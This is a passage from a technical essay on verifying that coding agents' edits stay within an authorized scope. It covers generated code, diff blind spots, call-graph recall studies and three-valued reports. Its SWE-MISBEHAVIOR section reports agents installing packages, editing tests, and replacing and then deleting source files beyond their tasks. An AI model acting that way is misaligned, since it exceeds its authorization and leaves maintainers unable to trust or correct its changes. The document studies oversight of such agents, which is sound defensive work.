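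But the models need maintenance. The Java framework WALA once supported web applications. A researcher who had worked on this problem at IBM told Antoniadis and colleagues that the last public remnants of that support were removed in 2012 because of "bitrot", meaning the code had stopped working as the software around it changed. Better support in one area can also expose gaps in another. Ruff's *Decorators and properties*, a change to a Python type checker, added special handling for `property`. This removed many false positives but introduced a batch of new ones, mostly because the checker couldn't yet handle some of the code it now recognized.

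A new version of a framework can break a static analyzer's model of it without any error message. The rules printed in the JackEE paper match names such as `javax.ws.rs.GET`, but the Java platform has since renamed these packages to begin with `jakarta`. In an application that uses the new names, the printed rules would find nothing, and the tool would still produce a call graph, but without the web requests. Companies also build their own layers on top of a framework, as Alfresco did with its web interface, and a general model of Spring may not cover them.

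The hardest cases are those where the program computes what it registers. tsgonest reads decorators in applications built with NestJS, a web framework for TypeScript, and generates descriptions of their web interfaces. According to tsgonest's *Rules & Limitations*, a controller (a class that handles requests) must give its address as a literal string or a list of literal strings. The tool includes a controller declared with `@Controller('users')`. If the code instead stores `'users'` in a variable called `prefix` and uses `@Controller(prefix)`, the tool prints a warning and omits the whole controller.

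tsgonest also recognizes only a fixed list of NestJS decorators. It can follow one that a developer imports under another name, but it can't look inside a function that returns a decorator. If a developer writes `ValidatedBody()`, which simply returns the standard `Body()`, the tool doesn't recognize it. The documentation offers a workaround, a comment that tells the tool where the parameter comes from, but it doesn't mention a warning for this case as it does for computed addresses.

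For a scope check, whether the tool warns about a skipped route matters more than how many routes it skips. After a warning, the check can mark the route as unknown so the maintainer can review it, but if the tool skips a route silently, the report shows no problem. The maintainer could find the computed addresses by starting the application before and after the edit and comparing the two route tables.

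## Generated code and changes that the diff does not show

When code is generated, the diff may not contain the code that runs. Generated code is source or machine code that a tool produces from a template, schema or other input. Changing the input changes the output too, but the repository may contain only one of them.

Suppose the billing service calls its payment gateway through thirty small functions, including `fetch_report` and `send_refund`. A generator, in this case a short script, writes them by filling in a template with the name of each operation. `fetch_report` often fails because the gateway is slow, so the maintainer asks the agent to make it retry and authorizes a change to the template:

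```diff
 def {{ name }}(payload):
-    return post("/{{ name }}", payload)
+    return post("/{{ name }}", payload, retries=3)
```

Fetching a report twice is harmless, but the other 29 functions now retry too. If the gateway pays a refund but its reply gets lost, `send_refund` repeats the request, and the gateway will pay the customer again unless it detects duplicates.

### Where the generated code is

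Many projects commit their generated files. If the agent edits the template and runs the generator, the diff shows changes to both the template and the generated code. Because only the template is in the authorized set, the check reports all thirty generated functions, and the maintainer can see `send_refund` among them.

But the agent may forget to run the generator, and then the diff shows only the input. The programming language Go has a command for running generators, `go generate`, but building or testing a program never runs it automatically, according to Go's *generate* (2026). The program therefore keeps its old functions, and refunds don't start to retry until someone next runs the generator, perhaps during an unrelated task.

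The agent could also edit `fetch_report` directly in the generated file. The diff then shows only the output, and the fix disappears the next time the generator runs. According to Go's *Package generate*, generators should discourage such edits by putting a comment that begins "Code generated" and ends "DO NOT EDIT." near the top of each file. A scope check can use the same comment to recognize generated files.

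Other projects generate files during the build and don't commit them. According to the Git manual, a project's `.gitignore`, the list of files for Git to ignore, normally covers such files. The diff therefore shows the template but none of the thirty functions. The template isn't valid Python, so the check finds no symbols in it and C is empty. Because the empty set is a subset of every set, the report is clean unless the tool marks files it can't parse as "unknown".

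A program can also create functions in memory while it runs:

```python
for name in OPERATIONS:
    globals()[name] = make_operation(name)
```

If the agent adds the retries to `make_operation`, the diff shows that edit but not the thirty functions, which never exist as source code. The check lists only `make_operation`, much as it listed only `logged` when the agent edited the shared decorator. Sometimes the diff shows neither the code generator's input nor its output. For example, SQLAlchemy, a Python database library, can build classes from existing database tables, so adding a column to a table can change a class without any edit to the repository.

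Even comments can be inputs to code generation. `go generate` runs commands written in specially formatted comments. It doesn't parse the file, so it also runs commands from matching lines inside multiline strings. In Kubernetes, a system for running software across many machines, a package must contain a comment with the tag `+k8s:deepcopy-gen=` to get generated functions for copying data, according to the project's *update codegen*. A check that ignores comments could miss an edit that adds or removes all the copying functions in a package.

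### Small edits and large diffs

Even when a project commits its generated code, little of a change may be readable in the diff. In Google's Protocol Buffers, a developer writes a schema defining the messages that programs exchange, and a compiler generates code from it. The Protocol Buffers *Python Generated Code Guide* explains that for Python the compiler outputs only code that builds descriptors, which describe the messages. A metaclass, a class that creates other classes, uses these descriptors to create the message classes when the program loads the file.

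Suppose the agent tidies a schema by deleting an option it considers outdated:

```diff
 edition = "2023";
-option features.enum_type = CLOSED;

 enum RefundReason {
   UNKNOWN = 0;
   DUPLICATE = 1;
   FAULTY = 2;
 }
```

With the option in place, setting a refund's reason to 7 raises an error, because the list has no such value. Without it, Protocol Buffers uses its default and accepts any 32-bit integer. Deleting the option affects every such list in the file the same way, unless the list has its own setting. If the billing service relied on the error to reject unknown reasons, it now lets them through. In the generated Python file, the main difference is in a long string of encoded bytes assigned to `DESCRIPTOR`. A changed-symbol check would list only that name, and a reviewer couldn't tell from the bytes what had changed.

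The generated file also depends on the installed Protocol Buffers library. Robinson writes in a comment in a library source file that the real implementation of all pure-Python messages is in that source file. A new version of the library could therefore change every message class while the schema and the generated code stay the same.

A generator upgrade can also do the opposite and produce a huge diff with no change in behaviour. Suppose a new version adds type annotations to every function it writes. In a project with 2,000 generated functions, this changes at least 2,000 lines and puts 2,000 functions in C. Such updates are easy to make. Go's original proposal for `go generate` gives the example of fixing a bug in yacc, a tool that generates parsers, and then using one command to update every file yacc had generated. Nobody is likely to read all 2,000 functions carefully, so a real change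 to `send_refund` could go unnoticed among them.

### Regenerating the output

Instead of reading the generated code, a reviewer can read the input and have a tool confirm that the output follows from it. An older Kubernetes script, Kubernetes' *verify generated files*, does this as follows:

1. It checks that the working folder has no uncommitted changes.
2. It copies the repository to a temporary folder and deletes everything there that isn't checked into Git.
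3. It runs the generators.
4. It asks Git which files now differ from the committed versions. If any do, the check fails and lists them.

This would catch both a template edit without regeneration and a hand edit to the generated file. Deleting the untracked files matters because a generator might otherwise use a leftover file that exists only on one developer's machine.

Some checks of this kind compare only some folders. *verify-codegen.sh*, a script from a package in Debian's archive, runs the generator in the existing working folder and compares only the subfolder `pkg`. Another script from the archive, *generated.sh*, uses a temporary copy but leaves several folders out of the comparison, including `vendor`, where Go projects usually keep copies of third-party libraries.

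The method works only if the generator always produces the same output from the same input. If it writes the current time into each file, every comparison fails. Everyone must also use the same version of the generator. Kubernetes specifies a version of `protoc`, the Protocol Buffers compiler, and generates the code in a container if that version isn't installed. All the inputs must also be in the repository. A generator that downloads its schema or reads an environment variable can produce different code from the same reviewed files.

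When a task includes both a template edit and a generator upgrade, the tool can separate their effects. It first runs the old generator on the new template, which shows what the template edit did. Then it runs the new generator on the same template, and any further differences come from the upgrade. The maintainer still has to decide whether those differences are harmless, because rerunning a faulty generator only reproduces the same faulty code.

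The retry edit would pass a regeneration check, because all thirty functions follow correctly from the new template. Generating the code from the old and new inputs and comparing the outputs is more useful for a scope check. The tool can then add the thirty functions to C even if the project never commits them. This is slower than parsing a diff and doesn't work for functions that exist only in memory, but it largely fixes the missing-symbol problem for the other two arrangements.

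### Other changes missing from the diff

`git diff` compares two versions of a repository's files. According to the Git manual, each version can be a recorded state, the files in the working folder, or the index (the changes prepared for the next commit). The diff doesn't show changes to anything stored elsewhere, and it abbreviates some of what is in the repository.

| What changed | What an ordinary Git diff shows | How a check could find the change |
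|---|---|---|
| Ignored files | Nothing | Save a copy before the agent starts |
| Binary files, such as images or compiled programs | Only that the file differs | Use a comparison tool for that format |
| Submodules (other repositories included at a fixed commit) | The old and new commit identifiers | Ask Git for the submodule's full diff |
| Files marked as generated | All changes, though GitHub hides them by default | Read the diff in Git, or expand the file on GitHub |
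| Installed packages | Nothing, unless a tracked file lists their versions | Compare the installed versions before and after |
| Environment variables | Nothing | Compare their values where the program runs |
| Databases | Nothing | Compare the data with an earlier copy |

Ignored files need a separate copy because Git has no earlier version to compare them with. They often include local settings, which can matter as much as code. Abdo and Brom's inventory would show a change to an ignored file in the project's folder, but not a package installed elsewhere.

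According to the Git manual, a diff by default shows only the commits at each end of a submodule change. A one-line update can therefore bring in thousands of lines of new code. A scope check should use the option `--submodule=diff`, which displays those lines.

Files marked as generated are a problem mainly for human reviewers. GitHub's documentation says that developers can hide files by default in diffs on the site by giving them the `linguist-generated` attribute. GitHub also detects some common generated files itself. A tool that reads the diff from Git still gets every line, so it may check more code than the reviewer sees.

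Lock files record the exact version of each library a project uses. According to *Syntax highlighting for deno.lock*, a post to users of the JavaScript runtime Deno, GitHub hides changes to `Cargo.lock` by default but shows changes to `yarn.lock`. The default depends on what each package manager's community prefers, and some communities think people should review these files. A new library version can change what `issue_refund` does, but a changed-symbol check would miss this because it would find no symbol in the lock file.

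Package installations and database changes are hard to notice afterwards unless someone recorded the earlier state. A log of the agent's commands can show that it ran `pip install`, but may not show everything the installation changed.

### SWE-MISBEHAVIOR: code, files and logs

*SWE-MISBEHAVIOR*, published in October 2026, examines the code, the files and the log of each run. The benchmark contains 7,427 tasks based on 115 real repositories. The agent has to complete a function in 3,076 of them, delete files or move functions between files in 3,211, and run or test a function in 1,140, a group the researchers call system interaction.

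They tested OpenHands, smolagents and Agno with three models each, and Claude Code with Sonnet 4.5. Each of these ten pairings ran 1,000 tasks, not the full set. The benchmark measures what happened with three instruments:

| Instrument | What it can detect | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Syntax-tree comparison of the target files with reference versions | Invalid syntax, changes to surrounding code or imports, a changed function signature, rewritten documentation | Edits to other files, and what the new code does |
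| Comparison of the repository's files before and after the run | Unrequested files, changed files and deleted files | Changes outside the repository, and temporary files the agent removed |
| A language model that judges the log | Package installations, changed settings, wasted computing time, which files the agent read, failure to do the task | Effects that don't appear in the log |

One run shows why all three are needed. OpenHands with Gemini 2.5 Flash had to complete a single function in a text-summarizing library. It did so, but also installed a package, installed the library in editable mode, changed a test file, and made and reverted changes in Git. The syntax-tree comparison looks only at the file with the requested function, so it would have missed all the extra actions. Comparing files could reveal the edited test, but only the log showed the installations.

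In another run, smolagents with the same model had to execute a function. It replaced one of the repository's source files with dummy content, ran the function, then deleted the file while cleaning up. The file comparison can detect this deletion regardless of what the agent reports in its final message.

On the system interaction tasks, Claude Code had no violations on any of the four syntax-tree measures, but it left behind unrequested files in 79% of runs, and the judge found unnecessary changes to the environment in 28%. Many of the new files were probably test scripts. A real changed-symbol check would examine more files than this syntax-tree comparison did, so it would detect functions in new Python files. It still wouldn't detect an installed package.

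### What the headline figures measure

The paper's abstract reports that agents silently compromised the integrity of their environment in 53% of cases. That figure is for OpenHands with Gemini 2.5 Flash on the 200 system interaction tasks, and it was the highest rate for any pairing of agent and model. The judge flagged 39 of the 100 runs in which the agent had to execute a function, and 67 of the 100 in which it had to test one. With the same model and tasks, the rate was 11% for smolagents and 5% for Agno. OpenHands had a rate of 16.5% with GPT-5 and 3.5% with Qwen3-Coder. The 53% is therefore a poor estimate for coding agents in general.

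It also depends on the judge, Gemini 3 Flash. Three people labelled 200 runs from across the benchmark, and the judge agreed with the majority on 92.5% of them when assessing the environment. But Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was −0.01, where 0 is the level expected from chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The researchers explain that violations were rare in the sample, so a judge could agree with people on most runs by reporting no violations.

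That is a reasonable explanation for the gap between the two numbers, but it doesn't make the judge reliable. Agreement of 92.5% means 15 disagreements in 200 runs. If violations were rare and both figures come from the same labels, kappa can be negative only if the judge and the majority never flagged the same run. So the labels give no evidence that the judge recognizes real violations. The 53% may still be roughly right, since a command such as `pip install` is easy to spot in a log, but somebody would have to check those 200 runs to know.

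The abstract also reports "dependency misinterpretation" in up to 98.5% of cases, a figure that comes from Agno with Gemini 2.5 Flash, again on system interaction. The judge flagged a run if the agent failed to read any file on a predefined list or read a file that wasn't on it, so even an agent that understood the code could be flagged for opening one extra file. The judge agreed closely with people on this measure (kappa 0.85). But the same pairing failed to do what the task asked in 97.5% of runs, so the figure is weak evidence of how a working agent handles dependencies.

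The third headline figure is that smolagents with GPT-5 modified "user inputs" in 50.5% of its code-generation runs. The agent was supposed to write the code in these runs, so the syntax-tree comparison covered only the function's documentation. The figure therefore counts edits like the documentation rewrite described earlier, not changes to existing code.

### Narrower tools for the agent

The researchers also tried to reduce these violations with CODE-KIT, which gives the agent written guidelines and special tools chosen for each task. One tool can replace only the body of a named function. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, CODE-KIT cut the average of the benchmark's 11 measures by 52% for smolagents and 32% for OpenHands.

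CODE-KIT was less successful at preventing changes to the environment. On system interaction tasks, the rate for OpenHands fell from 53% to 35%, but written rules alone reduced it almost as much, to 36.5%. For smolagents, the rate rose from 11% to 16% with CODE-KIT. The researchers note that none of their tools restrict this kind of action. OpenHands also kept its ordinary file editor and shell, so it could bypass the narrower tools.

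## How much static analysis has been measured to miss

Besides listing the edited symbols, a changed-symbol check could follow a call graph from `round_total` back to every function that calls it, and report `issue_refund` as possibly affected. The check would miss callers if the call graph left out their calls, and several groups of researchers have measured how many real calls these graphs omit.

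### Counting missed calls

Studies usually measure what static analysis misses by recording the calls a program makes while it runs and counting those absent from the static call graph. CGRizz starts from this comparison. If the billing tests trigger 200 different calls and the static graph contains 150 of them, the graph's recall is 75%.

Every miss found this way is real, because the call happened. But the number of misses is a lower bound, because a recording covers only the runs somebody made. The percentage of calls missed may be too high or too low, since the unrecorded calls may be easier or harder for the tool to find.

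### "Not reachable" functions that ran

*When Static Reachability Says No* (Zięba-Kozarzewski and Grzegorzewski, 2026) used this method to check a tool that filters security warnings. Scanners produce long lists of warnings, which teams shorten by dropping those about code the program can never reach. If the tool marks code as unreachable, nobody looks at the warning, so a wrong result can hide a problem in the same way as a clean report that misses a change to the refund code.

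Their pipeline, SourceLens, takes warnings from Semgrep, which searches source code for risky patterns. It then looks for a path to the flagged function in a call graph built by Joern, another code-analysis tool. The search starts from the top-level code of every file and any function named `main`. The researchers tested it on two small Python programs: asciinema, which records terminal sessions, and Sublist3r, which lists a website's subdomains.

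In asciinema, Joern marked 123 of the 134 functions as unreachable in its graph. The project's own test script ran 86 of those, and the total rose to 113 when the researchers added their own scenarios, such as uploading a recording to a local stand-in for the server. They wrote these scenarios after seeing Joern's results, partly to reach particular functions, so 86 is the more cautious count. In Sublist3r, Joern marked 24 of 98 functions as unreachable, and 19 of those ran. More might have run if the test machine had had network access, because the code that handles successful search results never ran.

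These two programs come from a set of five projects whose call graphs Salis and colleagues had drawn by hand to evaluate PyCG. Zięba-Kozarzewski and Grzegorzewski studied the two in which Joern's graph and the hand-drawn one disagreed. In one of the other three, the graphs agreed on all 23 "not reachable" verdicts. The remaining two didn't suit the method. In the first, only one of 81 functions was reachable from the chosen starting points in the hand-drawn graph, and in the second, both graphs lacked the script that starts the program. The error rates of 92% and 79% therefore apply to asciinema and Sublist3r and should not be expected in other Python programs.

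The hand-drawn graphs were also a poor substitute for running the program. In asciinema, Joern and the hand-drawn graph both showed 66 functions as unreachable, but 57 of them ran. Anyone who checked Joern against the hand-drawn graph alone would have counted all 66 results as correct.

### Which calls the tool missed

The researchers sorted the missing calls by how the code makes them:

| How the code makes the call | asciinema | Sublist3r |
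|---|---|---|
| Method of an object held in a variable, attribute or parameter | 18 | 0 |
| `with` block | 16 | 0 |
| Reading a property | 13 | 0 |
| Creating an object, which runs its `__init__` method | 7 | 2 |
| Class stored or passed around, then used later | 7 | 11 |
| Resuming a generator (a function that produces values one at a time) | 7 | 0 |
| Call that passes through library code | 4 | 2 |
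| Function passed as a parameter | 1 | 0 |
| Method called through `self` | 0 | 2 |
| Total | 73 | 17 |

Most of this is everyday Python, with no `eval` or computed module names. If `issue_refund` contained the line `with lock(payment):`, Python would call the lock's `__enter__` method at the start of the block and its `__exit__` method at the end, although neither name appears in the function. To tell which `send` will run in a line such as `gateway.send(...)`, a tool has to work out what kind of object `gateway` is. In Sublist3r, most of the missing calls come from one loop in `main` that creates an object from each search-engine class in a list.

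When a class's name began with a capital letter, Joern found the calls that created objects of that class, but it missed 9 of the 11 such calls for classes with lower-case names. A newer release of Joern produced quite different graphs for both programs but exactly the same "not reachable" verdicts.

A single missing call can make many functions look unreachable, depending on where it is. asciinema registers a class for each of its subcommands, such as `record` and `play`, and later creates and runs whichever one the user typed. Joern missed that step, so it judged the functions that depended on it unreachable. When the researchers added three missing calls to the graph, restoring the step for recording and playback, 27 of the functions that had run became reachable. A fourth call, to a function supplied as a parameter's default value, added 23. These four calls corrected 50 of the 113 wrong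 verdicts. Correcting all 113 took 50 added calls in total, most of which made only one function reachable. In Sublist3r, one call accounted for 11 of the 19 wrong verdicts.

Some wrong verdicts had more than one cause. Adding every missing call that depended on a stored or passed value corrected 67 of asciinema's 113 wrong verdicts. Adding only the calls that Python makes implicitly, as in `with` blocks and property reads, corrected 10. Adding both groups corrected 101, because the path to many functions included a missing call of each type. Improving a tool's handling of `with` blocks might therefore help little until the other gaps are fixed.

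### A rule that answers "unknown"

Zięba-Kozarzewski and Grzegorzewski also tested a rule that withdraws doubtful verdicts. It changes "not reachable" to "unknown" if at least one of these conditions holds:

- The function's name begins with an underscore, as the names of private methods and of methods that Python calls by itself usually do.
- The target is a class with no reached methods, or its name contains a word such as "plugin", which suggests that a framework uses it.
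- The graph has no calls to or from the target.
- The graph has fewer than one call for every two functions in the target's file.
- The graph as a whole is almost empty.

The rule withdrew 62 of the 113 wrong verdicts in asciinema and 15 of the 19 in Sublist3r. Without its first condition, the one about underscores, it withdrew only 14 in asciinema and none in Sublist3r.

Semgrep had raised six security warnings in the two programs, and five of them, all in asciinema, had a "not reachable" verdict. All five functions ran in the tests, but the rule left their verdicts unchanged. The rule looks mainly at the function and its file. The functions behind asciinema's subcommands had ordinary names and many recorded calls around them, and the missing call was several steps further up.

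A rule can withdraw every wrong verdict by always returning "unknown", so it also matters how many correct verdicts it withdraws. The researchers couldn't measure this because only 15 functions with a negative verdict never ran, which was too few for a useful comparison, and some of those may be reachable. In one test, they analysed a collection of Python packages as libraries, with every public function and the constructor of every public class as a starting point. The rule withdrew all 5,322 negative verdicts, which made it useless in that setup. This was unavoidable, since only functions whose names start with an underscore could be unreachable.

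### Earlier measurements

Salis and colleagues compared PyCG with the five hand-drawn graphs. It found 69.9% of the calls on average, ranging from 61.6% in Sublist3r to 89.7% in a program that classifies faces, and 99.2% of the calls it reported were real. It had done much better on 112 tiny programs that each test one language feature, finding every call in 103 of them. Small tests like these help locate faults, but they don't predict how a tool will do on a real project. Evaluations of security tools have the same problem. *Many Tools, Few Exploitable Vulnerabilities* (Hermann, Peldszus and Berger, 2026) reviewed 246 static analysers and concluded that their evaluations used custom benchmarks too small for a robust assessment.

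The 69.9% depends on the hand-drawn graphs being complete. One researcher spent about ten hours on each project, and the team then checked the output of three tools and added 90 missing calls, out of 2,506. This procedure can't find a call that the researcher and all three tools missed. When Zięba-Kozarzewski and Grzegorzewski later ran Sublist3r, 21 of the 87 direct calls they observed were missing from its hand-drawn graph. If PyCG missed those calls too, its recall on Sublist3r is below 61.6%.

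*DyPyBench* (2024), by Bouzenia, Krishan and Pradel, tested PyCG against recorded runs instead. The benchmark contains 50 Python projects with working test suites. PyCG produced call graphs for 39 of them and crashed or ran out of time or memory on the rest. Those graphs contained 49% of the calls that the tests triggered.

Much of what PyCG missed doesn't matter for a scope check. Usually, its graph lacked the function being called. Of these missing functions, 59% were methods of Python's built-in types, such as `strip`, which removes spaces from the ends of a string. An agent fixing the billing code wouldn't edit those methods. For roughly another 12% of the missing functions, PyCG and the recorder used different names for the same function. Leaving out the built-in methods and counting the naming differences as found would raise the share of called functions that PyCG found from 48.5%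 to nearly 80%. The higher figure is a rough calculation from the published percentages, but it is closer to what a maintainer would want to know.

For Java, *On the Recall of Static Call Graph Construction in Practice* (2020), by Sui, Dietrich and colleagues, reports a median recall of 0.884 across real programs. Sui's *An Investigation into the Unsoundness of Static Program Analysis* (2021) describes the experiment in more detail. The researchers ran 31 programs with developer-written and tool-generated tests, and checked which of the executed methods Doop had marked as reachable. Recall was higher for the generated tests (0.904) than for the developers' tests (0.859), probably because generated tests are less likely to exercise dynamic features.

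When the researchers switched on Doop's support for reflection, median recall rose to 0.935. But the analysis finished within six hours for only 20 of the 31 programs.

Reflective method calls were a minor cause, accounting for about 8% of the missed methods on average. Larger shares involved objects from native code (compiled code outside Java) or methods that the Java runtime calls by itself. Only about 21% of the missed methods belonged to the applications or their third-party libraries, and the rest were part of Java. Most of the programs had missed methods of their own that the runtime calls by itself. In a sample of these methods, 86% were static initialisers, which the CGRizz study left out.

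The worst results come from Android. In *Call Graph Soundness in Android Static Analysis*, Samhi, Just and colleagues (2024) collected 1,000 recent apps and ran each for five minutes while a program tapped and typed at random. On average, 13 static tools missed 61% of the methods that ran. To compare the tools fairly, the researchers used the 126 apps that every tool could analyse. These apps were probably among the simplest, so the tools may do worse on the others.

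The random input covered only 8% of an app's methods on average, so Samhi and colleagues argue that the true problem must be larger. They are right about the number of missed methods, but the true percentage could be higher or lower than 61%. Five minutes of random tapping runs a lot of start-up code, which the Android framework calls and which is especially hard for static tools to analyze, so the 61% may be too high. However, for one of the tools, the researchers saw no link across apps between the share of code that ran and the share that the tool missed.

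Samhi and colleagues also found that tools designed to be more precise, which give a maintainer fewer false alarms to read, missed more of the code that ran. FlowDroid, for example, lets the user choose how to build the call graph. It missed an average of 1,294 executed methods per app with the most cautious option and 1,965 with the most precise one.

### Why the figures differ

| Study | What the researchers compared the tool with | Share that the tool found |
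|---|---|---|
| Salis and colleagues | Hand-drawn graphs of 5 Python projects | 69.9% of calls |
| *DyPyBench* | Recorded tests of 39 Python projects | 49% of calls |
| Sui | Recorded tests of 31 Java programs | 88.4% of methods (median) |
| Samhi and colleagues | Five minutes of random input to Android apps | 39% of methods |
| Zięba-Kozarzewski and Grzegorzewski | Recorded runs of asciinema | 9% of functions |
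| Zięba-Kozarzewski and Grzegorzewski | Recorded runs of Sublist3r | 73% of functions |

The last two figures are calculated from the paper's counts and don't appear in the paper itself. Joern had reached 11 of the 124 functions that asciinema ran and 51 of the 70 that Sublist3r ran.

The results vary partly because some studies count calls and others count the functions or methods that a tool can reach. If ten functions call `round_total` and a tool misses nine of those calls, it can still reach `round_total` through the tenth, so counting functions makes the tool look better. Counting functions can also make a tool look worse, because it reaches a function only if it finds every call on some path from the start of the program. If it had a 70% chance of finding each call, independently of the others, it would find a given path of four calls only about 24% of the time. This is only an illustration,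 since real misses aren't independent and a function often has several paths leading to it.

Some evidence supports it, though. Zięba-Kozarzewski and Grzegorzewski cite a result from Huang and colleagues, in which PyCG's recall was 0.76 with every function as a starting point, but 0.61 when measured along call chains from the application's entry functions. In the Android study, about a fifth of the missed methods were entry points, which nothing in the app calls. The rest were further along the call chains that began at those entry points.

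Frameworks explain much of the remaining difference. An Android app consists largely of methods that the framework calls, while many of Sui's Java programs were libraries and tools with ordinary calls between their parts. The Android average also includes some very weak tools, such as SootFX, which missed nearly everything because it started its search only from threads.

For these reasons, it wouldn't make sense to average the figures or to treat any one of them as the recall of static analysis in general. Joern's results for asciinema and Sublist3r are 64 percentage points apart, although both are small command-line programs in the same language. A maintainer who wants to know how well a tool works on the billing service would have to record some of that service's runs.

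### Regression test selection

Regression test selection is the closest thing to a scope check that researchers have studied at length. A large project may have thousands of tests, and running them all after every edit takes time, so a selection tool works out which tests the edit could affect and runs only those. Like a scope check that follows calls, it starts from a change and has to find everything that might behave differently.

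Suppose the agent edits `half_up.py`. A test selection tool should run every test that rounds an invoice. If `round_total` loads the module through a name in a string, a static tool may miss the connection and skip those tests. Researchers call a tool safe if it never skips an affected test. Liu, Zhang and colleagues write in *More Precise Regression Test Selection via Reasoning about Semantics-Modifying Changes* that the ideal is to select all the affected tests and no others, but that aiming for this is often slower than running every test.

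*Reflection-Aware Static Regression Test Selection* (Shi, Hadzi-Tanovic and colleagues, 2019) compared STARTS, which selects tests by static analysis, with Ekstazi, which selects them by dynamic analysis. In an earlier study, the static approach had sometimes skipped tests that the dynamic one selected, and reflection was the only cause observed. The researchers therefore tried five ways to make STARTS handle reflection, using 1,173 versions of 24 open-source Java projects.

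They describe the results as negative. When reflection was ignored, selecting and running the tests took 69.1% of the time needed to run them all. The purely static fixes skipped no affected tests in these experiments, but they took at least 85.8% of the time, which removed more than half of the saving. One method that combined static and dynamic analysis took 91.2%. Another took 75.8%, but it could still skip a test if the result depended on the order in which the tests ran, as it can with the refund rule.

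*Reflection-aware static regression test selection* (Hadzi-Tanovic, 2018), an earlier thesis from the same project, tested techniques based on string analysis, which can resolve some computed names. They were the worst of the techniques tested, so imprecise that they often selected every test. A scope check that imprecise would often list the whole program as possibly affected.

Reflection was the only cause of skipped tests here but a minor cause of missed methods in Sui's study, probably because STARTS works with whole classes. If one class refers to another by name, a class-level tool can connect them without knowing which method calls which, so many of the gaps in the call graphs would do no harm. For instance, asciinema's start-up code refers to each subcommand's class by name when registering it, although Joern couldn't follow the later call. With reflection, a class's name may appear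 only in a computed string, which gives the tool no direct reference to find.

A scope check could likewise follow connections between files or classes instead of calls. It would probably miss less but report much more. Any edit in `totals.py` would flag every file that imports it, even if the edited function had nothing to do with refunds. Extra results are acceptable in test selection, because an unnecessary test only uses some computer time, but in a scope check a person has to read each extra warning.

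### From missing calls to missed scope violations

None of these studies tested a changed-symbol check on patches written by coding agents, and their percentages can't be converted into a rate of missed scope violations. The percentages are relevant only to an extended check that follows calls from the edited symbols, because the basic check doesn't use a call graph.

Even then, a missing call is often harmless. The extended check fails only if the agent's edit changes how the code at the other end of that call behaves, and the task didn't permit that change.

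Even a perfect call graph would miss some violations. A tool that listed `issue_refund` as a caller of `round_total` would give the same warning for the string version as for the correct fix. Tracing calls back from `round_total` wouldn't reveal the refund rule, because the rule affected `issue_refund` through a shared list.

To measure this directly, researchers would need a set of agent patches, each with an authorized set written down before the agent started. They would run the old and new versions on the same inputs and record which functions behaved differently. Maintainers who hadn't seen the check's report would then decide which of those differences the task allowed. The check's recall would be the share of forbidden differences that it reported. That recall would cover only behaviour that the chosen inputs brought out, so the number of misses would again be a lower bound. The maintainers'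 judgments would probably take the most work, because it isn't always clear what a task allows, as with the extra cent on some refunds.

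## What an authorization check may conclude from a clean report

Without such a study, the maintainer of the billing service can't say how often a clean report is wrong. But it is possible to say exactly what the report claims. The strongest conclusion it supports is this:

> The agent edited no symbol outside the authorized set between the base commit and the files as the agent left them. This conclusion covers only the files that the tool compared and parsed, and it depends on the tool's rules for assigning lines to symbols.

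"The change had no unauthorized effect" is a much stronger claim than this statement, and it needs all four premises of the argument from a clean report. When the agent made `round_total` return text, this statement was still true, but the change had an unauthorized effect because it let someone refund the same payment twice.

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* states that "a pass establishes only what that verifier can detect". It recommends tying each verdict to the version of the code, the version of the checker and the environment it ran in. For a changed-symbol check, the environment includes the Python version, since a function's line range in the syntax tree differs between Python 3.7 and 3.8. Some verdicts contain no information about the code, such as those from a style check that ran on an outdated copy of the repository or a model that judged a truncated diff without any warning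 that part was missing. A scope check that received half a diff could easily give a clean report, because it would miss any symbols edited in the other half.

### How often a clean report would be wrong

This example uses invented numbers to show what the error rate of clean reports depends on. Suppose agents make 1,000 changes, of which 100 exceed their scope in some way, including through their effects. The check catches 70 of the 100 and wrongly flags 45 of the other 900. That leaves 885 clean reports, 855 right and 30 wrong, for an error rate of 3.4%. The second column shows a weaker check that catches only 20 of the 100.

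| | Catches 70 of 100 | Catches 20 of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged changes | 115 | 65 |
| Flagged changes that exceed scope | 70 (61%) | 20 (31%) |
| Clean reports | 885 | 935 |
| Clean reports that are wrong | 30 (3.4%) | 80 (8.6%) |

The check missed four out of five violations, but its error rate was only 8.6% because most changes were within scope to begin with. A maintainer who accepted every change without a check would be wrong only slightly more often, since 10% of all the changes exceed their scope.

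The rate of wrong clean reports also depends on how often agents exceed their scope. If only 20 of the 1,000 changes did so, and the better check still caught 70% of violations and wrongly flagged 5% of the rest, 6 of its 937 clean reports (0.6%) would be wrong, even though the check itself had not improved. A low rate may only mean that the agent rarely exceeds its scope, so a team that advertises one should also publish the check's recall.

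### Adding "unknown" to the results

A check with only two results has to call a change clean whenever it finds no violation, even if it couldn't analyse part of the change. A third result avoids this. The check can apply the three in this order:

1. If any edited symbol is outside the authorized set, the result is "out of scope".
2. Otherwise, if the change meets any of a fixed list of conditions that the tool can't analyse, the result is "unknown".
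3. Otherwise, the result is "within scope", in the limited sense of the statement above.

The order matters because an out-of-scope edit that the tool found is still out of scope, even if the analysis has gaps. If the agent raises the limit in the decorator above `issue_refund`, a tool that handles decorator lines correctly should report "out of scope". "Unknown" is for cases like the shared decorator `logged`, where the agent had permission to make the edit but the new lines run inside forty other functions.

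| Condition for "unknown" | What could settle it |
|---|---|
| The edited code loads a module or finds a function through a computed name | The possible values of the name, or a recording of what the program loads |
| The edit changes a decorator that other functions use | A list of those functions, and tests of each kind |
| The edit changes a template, schema or other generator input | The generated code from before and after the edit |
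| The tool can't parse a changed file | A parser for that format, or a person who reads the file |
| The tool stopped early or received an incomplete diff | Another run |

These conditions don't cover every case. In the refund rule example, the agent changed one constant module name to another, so a condition about computed names wouldn't apply. The list should therefore also include edits that change which modules the program loads. No condition in the table covers the string version of `round_total` either, because that edit uses no dynamic feature.

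A report with three results might look like this, if `round_total` read the name of its rounding module from a settings file:

```
Compared:     commit 7e2a91c with the working folder
Parsed:       billing/totals.py
Not parsed:   config/settings.toml
Edited:       billing.totals.round_total (authorized)
Result:       unknown
Reasons:      computed module name in round_total
              changed file that the tool cannot parse
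```

The reasons are the most useful part, because they tell the maintainer where to look.

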